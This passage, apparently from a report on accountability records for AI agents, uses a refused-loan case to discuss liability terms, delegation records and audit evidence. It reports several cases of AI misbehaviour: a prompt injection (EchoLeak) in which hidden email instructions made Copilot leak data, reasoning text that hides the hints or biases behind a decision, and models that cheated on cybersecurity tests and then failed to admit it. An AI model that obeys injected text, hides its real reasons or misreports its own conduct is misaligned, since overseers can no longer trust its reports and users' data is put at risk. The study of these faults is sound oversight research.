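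Article 25 may be more useful against the fraud-checking company. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a tool, service or component for that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The fraud checker is probably not high-risk itself, but it is a tool used in a high-risk system. A lender that built its own loan agent could therefore insist on an agreement. If the lender bought the agent and connected the checker to it afterwards, it is less clear who has to make the agreement.

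A deployer can also become a provider under Article 25 by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying such a system, or giving another system a high-risk purpose, such as having a general office agent assess loans. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

For credit assessment, all of this starts in December 2027. The GDPR already requires the contract to let the lender audit how the fraud-checking company handles payslip data, if the company processes payslips only on the lender's instructions. For EU banks, the Digital Operational Resilience Act also requires contracts for critical or important outsourced technology to include rights of access and audit, but it does not cover every online lender.

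### What contracts add and take away

Otherwise, without a court order, the lender has to rely on its contract. A good contract would require the fraud-checking company to keep the file and the grounds for each flag for as long as an applicant can sue, and to hand them over within days of a dispute. It would also require the company to report incidents promptly and to give notice before changing its model. Observer expects large buyers to demand records like these before any law does. A small lender may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

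Those terms usually favour the supplier. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that, unless customers negotiate hard, suppliers provide software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy and reliability. Many also tell customers not to rely on what the AI produces, which for an agent includes its actions, even though customers buy agents to act for them.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what its agentic features do on their behalf and for overseeing those features in a way that suits the task. Users are also "solely responsible" for actions they take through connected apps. OpenAI's *Business terms* make business customers responsible for all activities under their accounts, and Anthropic makes consumers responsible for all actions Claude takes for them. The *AI Policy* of Scoro, a business software company, makes clients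 solely responsible for the actions and decisions of agents they create in its software and of outside agents they connect.

Companies have begun to impose similar terms on agents that only visit their systems. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use* hold whoever deploys an agent responsible for its errors, even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". A deployer could prove that its agent disobeyed a clear limit and still be responsible to the bank.

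Some suppliers accept more of the risk than others. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* reports that Docker, which makes software development tools, disclaims liability even for agent actions that nobody authorised or could have foreseen, while the data company Splunk appears to accept liability for defects in its AI features and for gross negligence. PromptArmor sells a service that tracks such clauses, so it has an interest in alarming its readers.

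Even a supplier that is liable may not pay much. According to Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*, the major providers typically limit damages to the previous 12 months' fees. Under that limit, a lender that paid its provider 60,000 euros in those 12 months and owes 500 applicants 400 euros each could recover at most 60,000 of the 200,000 euros it owes.

These terms only divide the cost between the companies that agreed to them. The contract doesn't bind the applicant, who never signed it, or the supervisor, so the lender still has to answer both, even if its supplier owes it nothing.

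### What practitioners worry about

*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) reports what people who manage these risks inside companies say they need. It is based on interviews with 10 AI governance practitioners and experts at companies expanding their use of agents, and a survey of 370 executives involved in governing AI.

The interviewees worried about connections they could not see. Their company's agent might deal with a supplier's agent that had access to a fourth or fifth company's systems without authorisation. They also worried about permissions, because an agent often runs with all the access of the employee who created it. One interviewee in healthcare described an employee who can see patient records, creates an agent, and shares it with a colleague who cannot see them. The colleague can then access the records through the agent. A log that recorded only the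 colleague and the agent would not show the problem, because it would omit whose permissions the agent was using.

The practitioners wanted an inventory of agents and their owners, a map of what each agent connects to, and a record of the permissions each agent had when it made a decision. In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic blocking of agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. The figure for human oversight of high-impact decisions, 40%, includes only "highly critical" answers, so it does not show that executives care less about oversight than about the other two.

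Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they do not explain how they recruited either group. Their percentages are weak evidence about companies in general. The permissions problem doesn't depend on those percentages, and any company can check whether its own agents have it.

### What disappears at a handoff

A delegation chain is the sequence from whoever gave the authority, through each agent and tool, to the final action. In the loan case, it runs from the lender's managers to the loan agent, then to the fraud-checking agent, and back to the loan agent, which refuses the application.

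Suppose the lender's log shows that its agent sent three pages of payslips and received a fraud flag, but the checker's log shows that it read two pages and returned the flag. Both logs may be accurate. The third page could have disappeared when the lender's software compressed the file, during transmission, or when the checker opened it. The companies could narrow down where it was lost if each had recorded a fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if the contents do. Matching fingerprints would show that the checker received exactly what the lender sent.

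The meaning of a record can also be lost when it passes between companies. The fraud-checking company may use a flag to mean "a person should look at these payslips", while the lender's agent treats it as proof of forgery. Both logs would contain the same flag, so an auditor could not find the misunderstanding from the logs alone. The auditor would also need the companies' agreed definition of the flag, if they had one.

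Jenkins and colleagues want companies to specify which decisions each of them controls, what evidence would show its part in an incident, and when a duty to monitor or intervene passes from one to another. The obstacle may be more commercial than technical. Observer points out that a record tracing a handoff also shows who is to blame, so the companies involved have little reason to create it. Aviation got its maintenance records because insurers and buyers required them.

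### How signed delegation records work

A digital signature can preserve some of what a handoff loses. The signer holds a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed exactly this text.

For the loan, a manager could sign a grant that lets the agent refuse loans of up to 10,000 euros until the end of the year, except where there is a fraud flag. The agent's scaffold would sign a narrower grant that lets the checker examine one file, identified by its fingerprint, and return a flag. The checker would sign its response along with the fingerprint and its software version. Before acting, each recipient would check that the signatures were valid, that the grant had not expired or been revoked, and that it gave no more power than the previous grant allowed. An auditor could repeat these checks later if the companies kept the records and the public keys.

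A valid signature on a grant shows that someone used the manager's key, but not that the manager read the grant or had the power to make it. The checker's signature shows that it raised the flag, but not that the payslips were forged. Signatures also can't reveal an action that an agent took without signing.

### A disputed ticket purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates for purchases by agents. Suppose a woman asks a shopping agent to buy two adjacent concert seats for no more than 150 euros as soon as tickets go on sale. She signs an intent mandate with a key on her phone. The mandate contains her request in words, conditions such as the price limit, and an expiry date.

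The agent finds two seats for 140 euros while she is at work. The ticket seller signs a cart that fixes the seats and the price. The card network and her bank then receive a payment mandate showing that an agent was involved and that she was not present. If she had been present, she would have approved the final cart herself.

At the concert, she finds an aisle between the two seats, and she disputes the charge. The bank can check her signature on the intent mandate, so she would struggle to claim that she never authorised a purchase. The price was below her limit and the mandate had not expired. The seller's signed cart lists row F, seats 12 and 13, which are the seats she got.

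The mandates still don't settle whether seats on either side of an aisle are "together", because she signed words that the agent had to interpret. If the agent had paid 170 euros, comparing the price with her limit would have shown that it had exceeded its authority. People who delegate purchases should therefore put the conditions they care about into fields that software can check, though few would think to specify that no aisle should separate the seats.

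The mandates don't establish who pays either. If she had used an OpenAI agent, under OpenAI's terms she would be responsible for the purchase and would be directed to raise any error with her bank. Dickinson Wright notes that under a law adopted in nearly every US state, an order placed by software can bind the software's user even if nobody reviewed the deal. She might argue that the company operating the shopping agent was legally her agent and had to act in her interests. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* suggests that a court would look at how she configured the shopping agent and what terms she accepted. According to TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*, JPMorgan Chase's head of merchant services has said it isn't clear who must correct a mistaken purchase.

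### Can responsibility always add up?

Better records would help with lost pages and forgotten limits. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some groups of people and agents, no record could make responsibility add up. They divide responsibility for an outcome into shares and set four conditions:

- Attributability: only those who causally affected the outcome can have a share.
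- Foreseeability: nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share must be more than trivial.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The conditions conflict in certain feedback loops between people and agents, such as when a doctor corrects a diagnostic agent and the agent adapts to the corrections. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

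Let Λ be the lowest score of any agent in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that when the loop as a whole produces an outcome, no participant can foresee it with a probability above 1 − Λ. With n participants, their shares of responsibility then total at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n. In a loop of three with Λ at 0.7, each participant can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so at least a tenth of it belongs to nobody. An audit cannot remove this gap unless it also makes the agents less autonomous.

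The theorem probably describes few real deployments. It assumes that the connections between participants stay fixed and that their reactions settle into a stable pattern. None of the three systems in Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples reaches the point of conflict. The hospital scores 0.175 and the trading firm 0.621, against a threshold of about 0.667, and the government office has no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga produce a conflict only by raising the trading agents' autonomy to 0.7. They also tested 3,000 simulated groups, but acknowledge that this checks the model's consistency, not its fit to deployed systems. The refused loan falls outside the theorem because no person took part in the loop.

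The foreseeability condition is a bigger problem, because it leaves responsibility unassigned even without AI. Suppose a driver knowingly takes a one-in-ten risk of a crash, and crashes. Under this condition the driver can bear only a tenth of the responsibility, even if nobody else was involved.

A high autonomy score also doesn't show that the outcome was unforeseeable. If 95% of flagged applications end in refusal, the lender's staff can foresee a refusal with 95% confidence without knowing how the checker works.

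### Liability without a traced cause

Courts do not limit responsibility in this way. In a negligence case, a company can be fully liable for an unlikely harm if a careful company would have guarded against it. When several companies contribute to one indivisible harm, many legal systems hold each liable for the whole amount. The injured person can collect all of it from one company, which can then claim a share from the others. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cite this rule, called joint and several liability, as a precedent for sharing accountability in a group.

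Courts have sometimes gone further and assigned liability without knowing who caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, who could not prove whose shot hit his eye. California's Supreme Court held both liable unless one could show the shot was not his. A similar rule for the loan would let the applicant recover damages from the lender or the fraud-checking company without finding out where the third page of the payslips went. But the applicant would have to show that both companies had been careless, and courts rarely use this exception.

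Under these rules, a court can award a victim full compensation without dividing the cause into exact shares, which addresses the practical problem raised by the theorem. The lender cannot use the rules to work out which part of its system to fix. It would also need evidence of what happened at the handoff to recover a fair share from the other company.

### The lender's question about the loan

The lender wants to know whether its agent was authorised to refuse the loan without review. The log doesn't record what authority the agent was given, so the lender has to check the agent's permissions, its own lending policy and its supplier's terms.

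The agent's permissions evidently let it refuse the loan, but in the supervisor's scenario it no longer had the authority to do so on 5 December. A signed grant of authority might not have stopped the refusal. If a manager had signed one in November that allowed refusals without review, and nobody had revoked it when the policy changed on 3 December, it would still have passed every check on the 5th. The grant would at least have shown who gave the authority and that the lender failed to withdraw it.

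The supplier's terms may also have required review. If the agent runs on Claude, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review a decision to approve or deny a loan before the lender acts on it. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, and the applicant must be told that AI was involved. These rules took effect on 12 November, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). Anthropic could suspend the lender's access if the lender broke them, but the applicant probably could not enforce them.

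The policy makes an exception when the model only applies a fixed rule and exercises no judgement about the person. The lender could try to claim this exception by saying that its agent simply refused every flagged application. But it would still have broken its own policy on review, and, as in the SCHUFA case, it would be admitting that another company's system had in effect decided the outcome, for reasons the lender cannot provide.

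## Turning a question into a list of records to keep

The supervisor, the court, the applicant and the lender all have questions about the refused loan that no one can fully answer from the lender's log. The lender could have found the gaps before it launched the agent by listing the questions it was likely to face, working out which facts it would need to answer them, and making sure that some system recorded those facts and kept them long enough.

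### From a question to a record

The first step is to write the question as the party would ask it about a single decision. The supervisor might ask, "Did your policy require a person to review this refusal, and did anyone do so?" "Is your agent compliant?" is too vague, because nobody could tell which records they would need to answer it.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies the same test to companies' claims about their agents. Before anyone examines the evidence, the company and its auditor should fix the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. In an invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. Zhao narrows this to emails with attachments that the agent sent in March. Each must be covered by a permission that a person approved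 beforehand and that names the recipient and the file. The new claim leaves out some emails, but an auditor can check it. Fixing the definition early also stops the firm from waiting until a dispute has begun to choose whichever meaning of "approve" suits its records.

The lender then lists the facts needed to answer the question. For the supervisor, these are the time of the refusal, the policy in force then, what that policy required for flagged applications, whether this application was flagged, and whether anyone reviewed the refusal. The list has to include facts that would count against the lender. It should also distinguish "nobody reviewed this" from "the review software was down", since an empty field could mean either.

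Comparing the list with a standard set of evidence properties helps to catch anything missing. Solozobov names eight in his maturity model but does not define each one, so the descriptions here are inferred from the names.

| Evidence property | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Actor identity | Which agent or person acted |
| Principal authority | Who gave the agent the power to act, and within what limits |
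| Action boundary | What the agent did, and where that action began and ended |
| Policy basis | Which rules applied, and in which version |
| Decision basis | The grounds for the decision |
| Data and resource touch | Which data and systems the agent read or changed |
| Lifecycle context | When the action happened, and what came before and after it |
| Verification strength | How well an outsider can check that the record is genuine |

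Each fact also needs a system that can record it. The scaffold handles every tool call, so it can record the fraud flag and the time of the refusal. The policy in force, with the date it took effect, has to come from wherever managers approve policies, because the scaffold can record only the version the agent was given. In the supervisor's scenario, engineers gave the agent the new policy six days late, so the scaffold would have recorded the old version, which allowed the refusal. If the lender recorded both versions, the log would show the breach and its cause.

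The facts needed to answer a question are usually spread over several systems. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) surveyed more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions. None covered all four of the model's output, the rules, the links to other systems and the oversight of the decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) divides control of an agent between one layer that judges its plans and four that enforce the judgement, covering the network, identity, devices and data. Tallam wants a single record to link the judgement to what each of the other layers did. *Authorization Decision Log*, a standard from Logius, the Dutch government's IT agency, describes systems in which one component decides whether to allow a request and another enforces the decision. The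 deciding component is a natural place to record the rule it applied.

Who writes the record also matters. In Zhao's example, the agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email to a press address, but the server that issues permissions has no permission on record for that email. An auditor with only the agent's log might have accepted the confirmation as approval. For the loan, the software that human reviewers use should record each review, so that nobody has to rely on the loan agent's log.

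When several companies are involved, someone also has to make sure their records can be matched. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this job to whoever operates the orchestration layer. That works if one company runs all the agents. But in the loan case, the lender runs only its own scaffold, so it needs the fraud-checking company to store the lender's application number with each flag.

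Finally, the lender decides how long to keep each fact. It should keep a fact for as long as anyone with a right to ask about it can still do so, which may be years if the question could reach a court. Keeping a policy version that long is easy because it takes up almost no space and contains nothing private, but keeping payslips is much harder to justify.

### Why starting from the logs fails

Many companies would work in the opposite direction, starting with what the agent's software already logs and asking what it could prove. This is cheaper, and a company should use its existing logs where they contain the right facts. But developers design most logs to find faults, so they contain plenty about tool calls and errors and little about policies or grants of authority. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) compares one example from each of six vendors' toolkits and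 protocols. All six fully recorded the agent's action, but three had no record of the policy behind it.

The gap is easy to miss because the log often contains something close to the missing fact. Solozobov gives the example of a firewall that checks an agent's tool calls. If the firewall permits a call that destroys data, its log records only the permission, though it seems to cover the destruction too. In *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a scoring rule that accepted any trace as sufficient was wrong in 48 of 64 test cases.

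Copying a ready-made list of fields can lead to the same mistake. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a standard from the software security group OWASP calls for the approver's identity, the time, the parameters of the action and the outcome. A lender that recorded all four would know who approved a refusal, but not whether its policy required approval. Solozobov's own schema has ten compulsory fields, including the output, the time and whether a person overrode the decision. They omit the policy version, although his fuller records have a place for it.

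*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a list of events is not enough to support the legal findings it considers. It says the record must also classify events by their legal role and show how they are related, for instance by linking a review to the refusal it approved. The paper describes an experiment that could refute this claim but reports no results. The point about links is still convincing, because a log could show that an employee reviewed something at 14:03 without showing that it was the refusal in question.

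### When the surviving records are enough

Solozobov expresses the connection between questions and evidence as a formal relation. Let Q be the set of questions that outside parties are entitled to ask, P the set of evidence properties, and E the set of evidence sources, such as an agent's log or a public incident report. The sufficiency relation is

S ⊆ Q × P × 2^E

where 2^E is the set of all possible combinations of sources. A question, a property and a combination of sources belong to S if those sources establish that property well enough to answer that question. To answer the whole question, the sources must do this for every property it needs.

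The lender's log alone is not enough to establish the policy basis for the supervisor's question, but it would be enough with a dated archive of lending policies. If somebody has overwritten the archive, it can't fill that gap, because evidence counts only if it survives until someone asks for it.

A log can therefore be called sufficient only for a particular question. The lender's log is enough to show that the agent refused the loan at a certain time, but not who gave the agent the power to refuse it. Extra sources help only if they add information needed to answer the question. Records from ten more systems would make the refusal harder to deny, but they would not reveal the policy.

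Solozobov limits his method to deployments where authority comes from a single party. The loan involves two companies, so it is a harder case. The relation can still show which facts are missing, but not whether the lender can get them from the fraud-checking company.

### How one missing field can make rules undecidable

Nian and colleagues approach the problem from the auditor's side. They argue that a defensible verdict on an agent's conduct depends on five dimensions of the evidence:

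- Action recoverability: what happened?
- Lifecycle coverage: in what context did it happen?
- Policy checkability: is it possible to determine whether the action complied?
- Responsibility attribution: who was responsible?
- Evidence integrity: is the evidence trustworthy?

These overlap with the eight properties but are a useful second check. Lifecycle coverage, for example, includes retries and blocked attempts. A lender could fill in "lifecycle context" with a timestamp and leave out that its agent called the fraud checker twice and got a clean result the first time, which an auditor asking about the context would want to know.

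The lender's log fails most clearly on policy checkability. Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts when an action is checked against a rule: the action complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. By their proposition about missing facts, described earlier, the third verdict follows whenever a fact needed to check the rule is missing from every log entry that could have supplied it.

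A missing field does more damage than a missing entry. If the lender loses one log entry, it may be unable to account for one refusal, but a log with no field for the policy version creates a problem for every refusal and every rule that depends on the version. In the supervisor's earlier sample, 30 of 300 entries lacked the version. Without the field, all 300 would lack it, and the log could not show that any unreviewed refusal broke the rule.

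The result depends on which facts a verdict requires. If a person reviewed the refusal, it complied with the review rule under either version of the policy, so the verdict doesn't depend on the version. The proposition also covers only the log, and other records may supply what the log lacks. It doesn't cover rules that require interpretation, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

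In Zhao's example, no surviving record shows permission for one of the emails, but the firm lost the permission server's log for that hour when it moved its storage, so a valid permission may have existed. Zhao would therefore call the email "undecidable" rather than a violation, and report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. This seems right for judging the email, though a regulator could reasonably penalise a firm whose logs kept disappearing.

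### The four questions about the loan

The parties' questions are:

- Supervisor: did the policy in force require a person to review this refusal, and did anyone do so?
- Court: whose system produced the false flag, on what grounds, and could the lender have known it was wrong?
- Applicant: what did the lender hold against me, and would a correct reading of my payslips have changed the result?
- Lender: was our agent authorised to refuse this loan without review?

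The table shows which properties each question needs and whether the lender's log contains them. A dash means the question does not need the property.

| Evidence property | Supervisor | Court | Applicant | Lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor identity | Recorded | Recorded | – | Recorded |
| Principal authority | – | – | – | Missing |
| Action boundary | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
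| Policy basis | Missing | – | Missing | Missing |
| Decision basis | – | Missing | Missing | – |
| Data and resource touch | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| Lifecycle context | Recorded | Recorded | – | Recorded |
| Verification strength | Recorded | Recorded | – | – |

The lender's log covers five of the eight properties but doesn't fully answer any of the four questions, because each question needs at least one of the three missing properties. Five may be too high a count, because in Solozobov's software "action boundary" includes the agent's permissions and settings at the time. By that standard, the log covers only four.

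The log already shows a flag and no human reviewer. If it also recorded which version of the policy was in force, the supervisor could see that the policy required a review.

The lender needs to record the grant of authority as well as the policy version. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the state of the delegation chain at the time of each call, not just the final permission. For the loan, this would show who had given the agent its authority, what limits applied, and whether anyone had withdrawn that authority. Both entries are short, and the lender can make them without outside help.

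The applicant and the court would still lack the grounds for the flag. The applicant also needs the policy version, because a fair rerun has to use the lending criteria that applied at the time. But rerunning the lender's agent can't show what the checker misread. The fraud-checking company would have to record which page and feature raised the flag, for example "employer's tax number unreadable, page 3", and the version of its agent. Such an entry is useful even though it doesn't show what happened inside the model. The lender can get it only if its contract requires the company to keep it.

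### What incident investigators need

Other questions lead to different lists. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask what caused an agent to do harm. They divide possible causes into system factors, such as training and design; contextual factors, such as the task, tools and available information; and cognitive errors, in which the agent fails to register, interpret, weigh or act on its inputs properly. "Cognitive errors" describes faulty behaviour and doesn't assume that an agent has a humanlike mind.

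Their table matches each kind of information to the causes it can help identify. This is a condensed version.

| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts, scaffold logs, system documentation, change logs | Yes | – | – |
| User prompts, outside information such as web pages, tool details | – | Yes | – |
| Reasoning text, responses and actions, times and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
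| Exact settings and access to the model, mainly for reruns | Yes | Yes | Yes |

System prompts are the developer's standing instructions to the model. Tool details include the tool's version, access requirements, errors and state, such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it.

Ezell and colleagues would put only some of this in every incident report. The report should name the exact model and system version and the tools involved, and can include logs with personal details removed. Developers and deployers should keep the complete logs, the documentation and the change logs, and give them to investigators on request. A serious incident might justify access to the model itself.

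EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much an investigation can establish without such records. Copilot can read a user's email and files. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user clicking anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it.

Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the scaffold had neither filtered out the malicious email nor blocked the leak, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden text from the user's request or had distinguished them and followed the hidden text anyway. The first fault might call for clearer labelling of outside text, and the second for changes to the model's training. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning text to find out which fault occurred. The investigator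 could also use the change log for Copilot's defences to check whether Microsoft's fix dealt with the cause or only with the attack that the researchers had found.

This list covers causes thoroughly, but it omits the deployer's own policy and who authorised the agent. A lender that followed it exactly might be able to explain the false flag and still be unable to answer the supervisor. An investigator's list is therefore a poor substitute for asking what each of the other parties will want to know.

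### Two precedents: driving and securities trading

Rule-makers have already turned specific questions into short lists of fields to record. UN Regulation 157, for example, covers automated lane keeping systems, which can steer a car and control its speed without the driver's constant attention. After a crash, the police, insurers and courts need to know whether the person or the system was driving.

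The regulation requires a recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving, which logs and timestamps events such as the automated driving system's activation and deactivation, its requests for the driver to take over, and emergency manoeuvres. Investigators can then see who had control and when, without a recording of everything the car did. An expert group proposed the recorder's requirements in March 2020 (GlobalAutoRegs, *ALKS*, 2020).

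Regulators also considered how people would get the data. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that such recorders must keep data for a defined period, let authorised parties retrieve it in a standard format, and prevent tampering. In the UK, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* asks manufacturers how to download the data and how long the recorder keeps it.

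Securities regulators had a similar question about who or what might be responsible for market abuse. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) splits it into two fields in the transaction reports that investment firms submit. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that decided to buy or sell, where the firm traded for itself or had discretion over a client's money. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm that decided how to carry out the trade, for instance by choosing the trading venue. The split is useful because either decision could be abusive.

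Each algorithm needs a designation unique to its code or trading strategy. If several people in the firm made the investment decision, the firm must name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance so that it can't choose a convenient person after an investigation starts.

A lender could copy this by adding a field for who or what decided each application. An entry such as "Loan agent, version 12" would make clear that no person decided. The lender would also have to settle in advance whether a refusal based on a fraud flag counts as the decision of its own agent or of the fraud checker. The agent's version number should change whenever someone edits its instructions, because new instructions can change how it behaves even if its code stays the same.

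These precedents are simpler than most uses of agents. A car has two possible drivers, and securities trades are alike enough to fit a standard form. The fields record only who or what was in control, not whether the decision was justified. Still, the precedents show that regulators can require a short list of facts without specifying the whole log, as the lender's supervisor needs to do.

### Questions that nobody foresaw

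The main weakness of the method is that a company cannot list questions it hasn't thought of. For instance, before the checker misread a scanned payslip, the lender might have seen no reason to record which payslips were scans. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) points out that the party giving an account and the party receiving it may disagree about what is relevant, and that what is relevant can change over time. There may be no provably correct choice of what to record.

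It is better for the lender to keep a broad record for a short time and a narrow one for much longer. Keeping everything forever would be expensive and would leave the lender with years of other people's payslips, which privacy law would probably not allow.

Cars already do the first part. The rules for event data recorders on EUR-Lex, the European Union's database of laws, describe a recorder that continuously updates temporary storage with new readings and, in a crash, saves the data from the moments around it. The rules also require the recorder to record sensor failures, so an investigator can tell a failed sensor from a working one that detected nothing.

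Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete agent logs for a default period and extending it if an incident needs investigation. The default would be longer for riskier uses, such as helping people make financial decisions. Solozobov's schema has three tiers, from a minimal record of every decision to a full record of high-stakes ones. The lender would need to add the policy version to the minimal record before using it as its long-term record.

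The lender's broad record might contain the payslips as the checker received them, every tool call in full, and the agent's instructions. The narrow record would contain the policy version, the grant of authority, the names of the agents and any reviewer, the stated grounds for a flag, and fingerprints of the files. The lender should not delete the broad record of a case after receiving a complaint, a request for personal data or a supervisor's enquiry about it.

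The lender should also keep full records of some cases that nobody has complained about. For every 10,000 applications, it could keep the records of all 189 that were flagged and a random 1% of the rest, or about 98 more. It would then hold fewer than 3% of its full records for the longer period. If a supervisor later suspected that scans caused false flags, they could use the 98 unflagged cases to estimate how common scans normally were, and compare that with the flagged cases.

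Even the short retention period has to last until the first question arrives. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. An applicant who asks the lender for an explanation in the fourth week may not get a reply until the eighth, and by then the model provider could have deleted its copy. The lender therefore can't rely on its suppliers' default periods.

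Fingerprints have limits as well. A fingerprint can't recreate a blurred copy of a payslip that the lender's software made and later deleted.

Some questions will still come too late or depend on a fact that no system recorded. The lender should then add the missing field for future decisions, though the applicant whose question revealed the gap may never get an answer.

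## Questions about why the agent acted

A lender can log the policy version, but it cannot reliably log why its agent refused someone. One difficulty is that people who ask "why" can want different things. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that engineers and regulators will make little progress on explanations until they have a clear idea of what counts as a good one.

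### Four meanings of "why"

| Meaning | Question about the loan | Who mainly needs it | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rule applied? | Did the policy allow a refusal based on a fraud flag alone? | Supervisor, lender | Policy versions and grants of authority |
| Which inputs changed the result? | Would the agent have approved the loan without the flag? | Applicant, court | Reruns from saved inputs |
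| What was the agent trying to achieve? | Did its actions serve to assess the applicant, or just to clear the queue? | Engineers, incident investigators | Instructions, logged actions and, with caution, reasoning text |
| What inside the model produced the output? | Which calculations turned a blurred page into a flag? | Model developer, researchers | Experiments on the model itself |

Only the question about rules has an answer that someone can look up, and only if the lender kept the right records. Answering the question about inputs requires running a test that uses the records. A log can show the goal the lender gave its agent, but the agent's actions may have served a different one. "Trying" here refers to the outcome the actions tend towards and doesn't assume that software has wishes.

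Researchers need access to a model's internal calculations to find out what happened inside it, and a lender renting a commercial model doesn't have that access. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, decoded those calculations layer by layer to follow a piece of information through several small models. A developer might need this kind of analysis to stop a fraud checker from misreading scans. The supervisor, the court, the applicant and the lender can settle their questions about the loan without it.

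A company can easily explain a refusal by citing a rule, such as "We refused you because our policy excludes flagged applications," without telling the applicant whether the flag made any difference. The agent might have refused the loan over the credit history anyway.

### Testing what reasoning text leaves out

The reasoning text that many models write before acting may omit what changed the result, even when it seems to answer all four questions. Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning text mentions the hint.

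Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned it only 25% of the time, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%. The texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a more detailed account is not necessarily more honest.

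Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can run. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning text acknowledged the hint about 70% of the time, ranging from 40% to 90% across models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75%, almost twice its earlier result. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more generous, and the company serving the model may have updated it between the tests. A lender therefore can't apply a percentage from one study to its own agent.

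By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. The prompt included an instruction to select exactly one answer, which may have encouraged short replies and so explain some of the gap. Even so, a deployer that saves only an agent's final message discards the more informative text.

In the loan case, the fraud flag reached the lender's agent as a tool result, and models appear less likely to acknowledge using information that arrives that way. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, asked 15 open-weight models about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. They included a clue to the user's own views, worded identically, in either the user's message or a tool result. When an answer followed the user's views, the reasoning text was less likely to state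 the decision to tailor it if the clue had come from a tool. The difference appeared in all 15 models and ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

Telling the models to name the source of every relevant fact did not reliably help. On a related measure, the gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. A model may cite a fraud flag more readily than a user's politics, because a fraud flag is an accepted reason to refuse a loan. Still, the lender shouldn't count on getting a full account just by instructing the model to give one.

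In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of invented loan applications meant to differ in only one detail. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from a majority religion. When the decision differed within a pair, the model's reasoning text cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair with identical finances, it refused one application, writing that the debts were too large, and approved the other, writing that good credit outweighed them. An auditor who read only the refusal would have found an ordinary financial reason.

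Some of those pairs may also have differed in other ways, though the researchers discarded 42% of the factors they considered because of that risk. The result still makes it hard to treat reasoning text as a statement of reasons.

Asking the agent afterwards isn't much better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each. All five broke the rules in some runs, for instance by looking up answers online. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time when asked. Some had written almost no reasoning about the step in question. AISI's December post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), indicates that visible reasoning is becoming less informative as models improve.

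### Incomplete or false?

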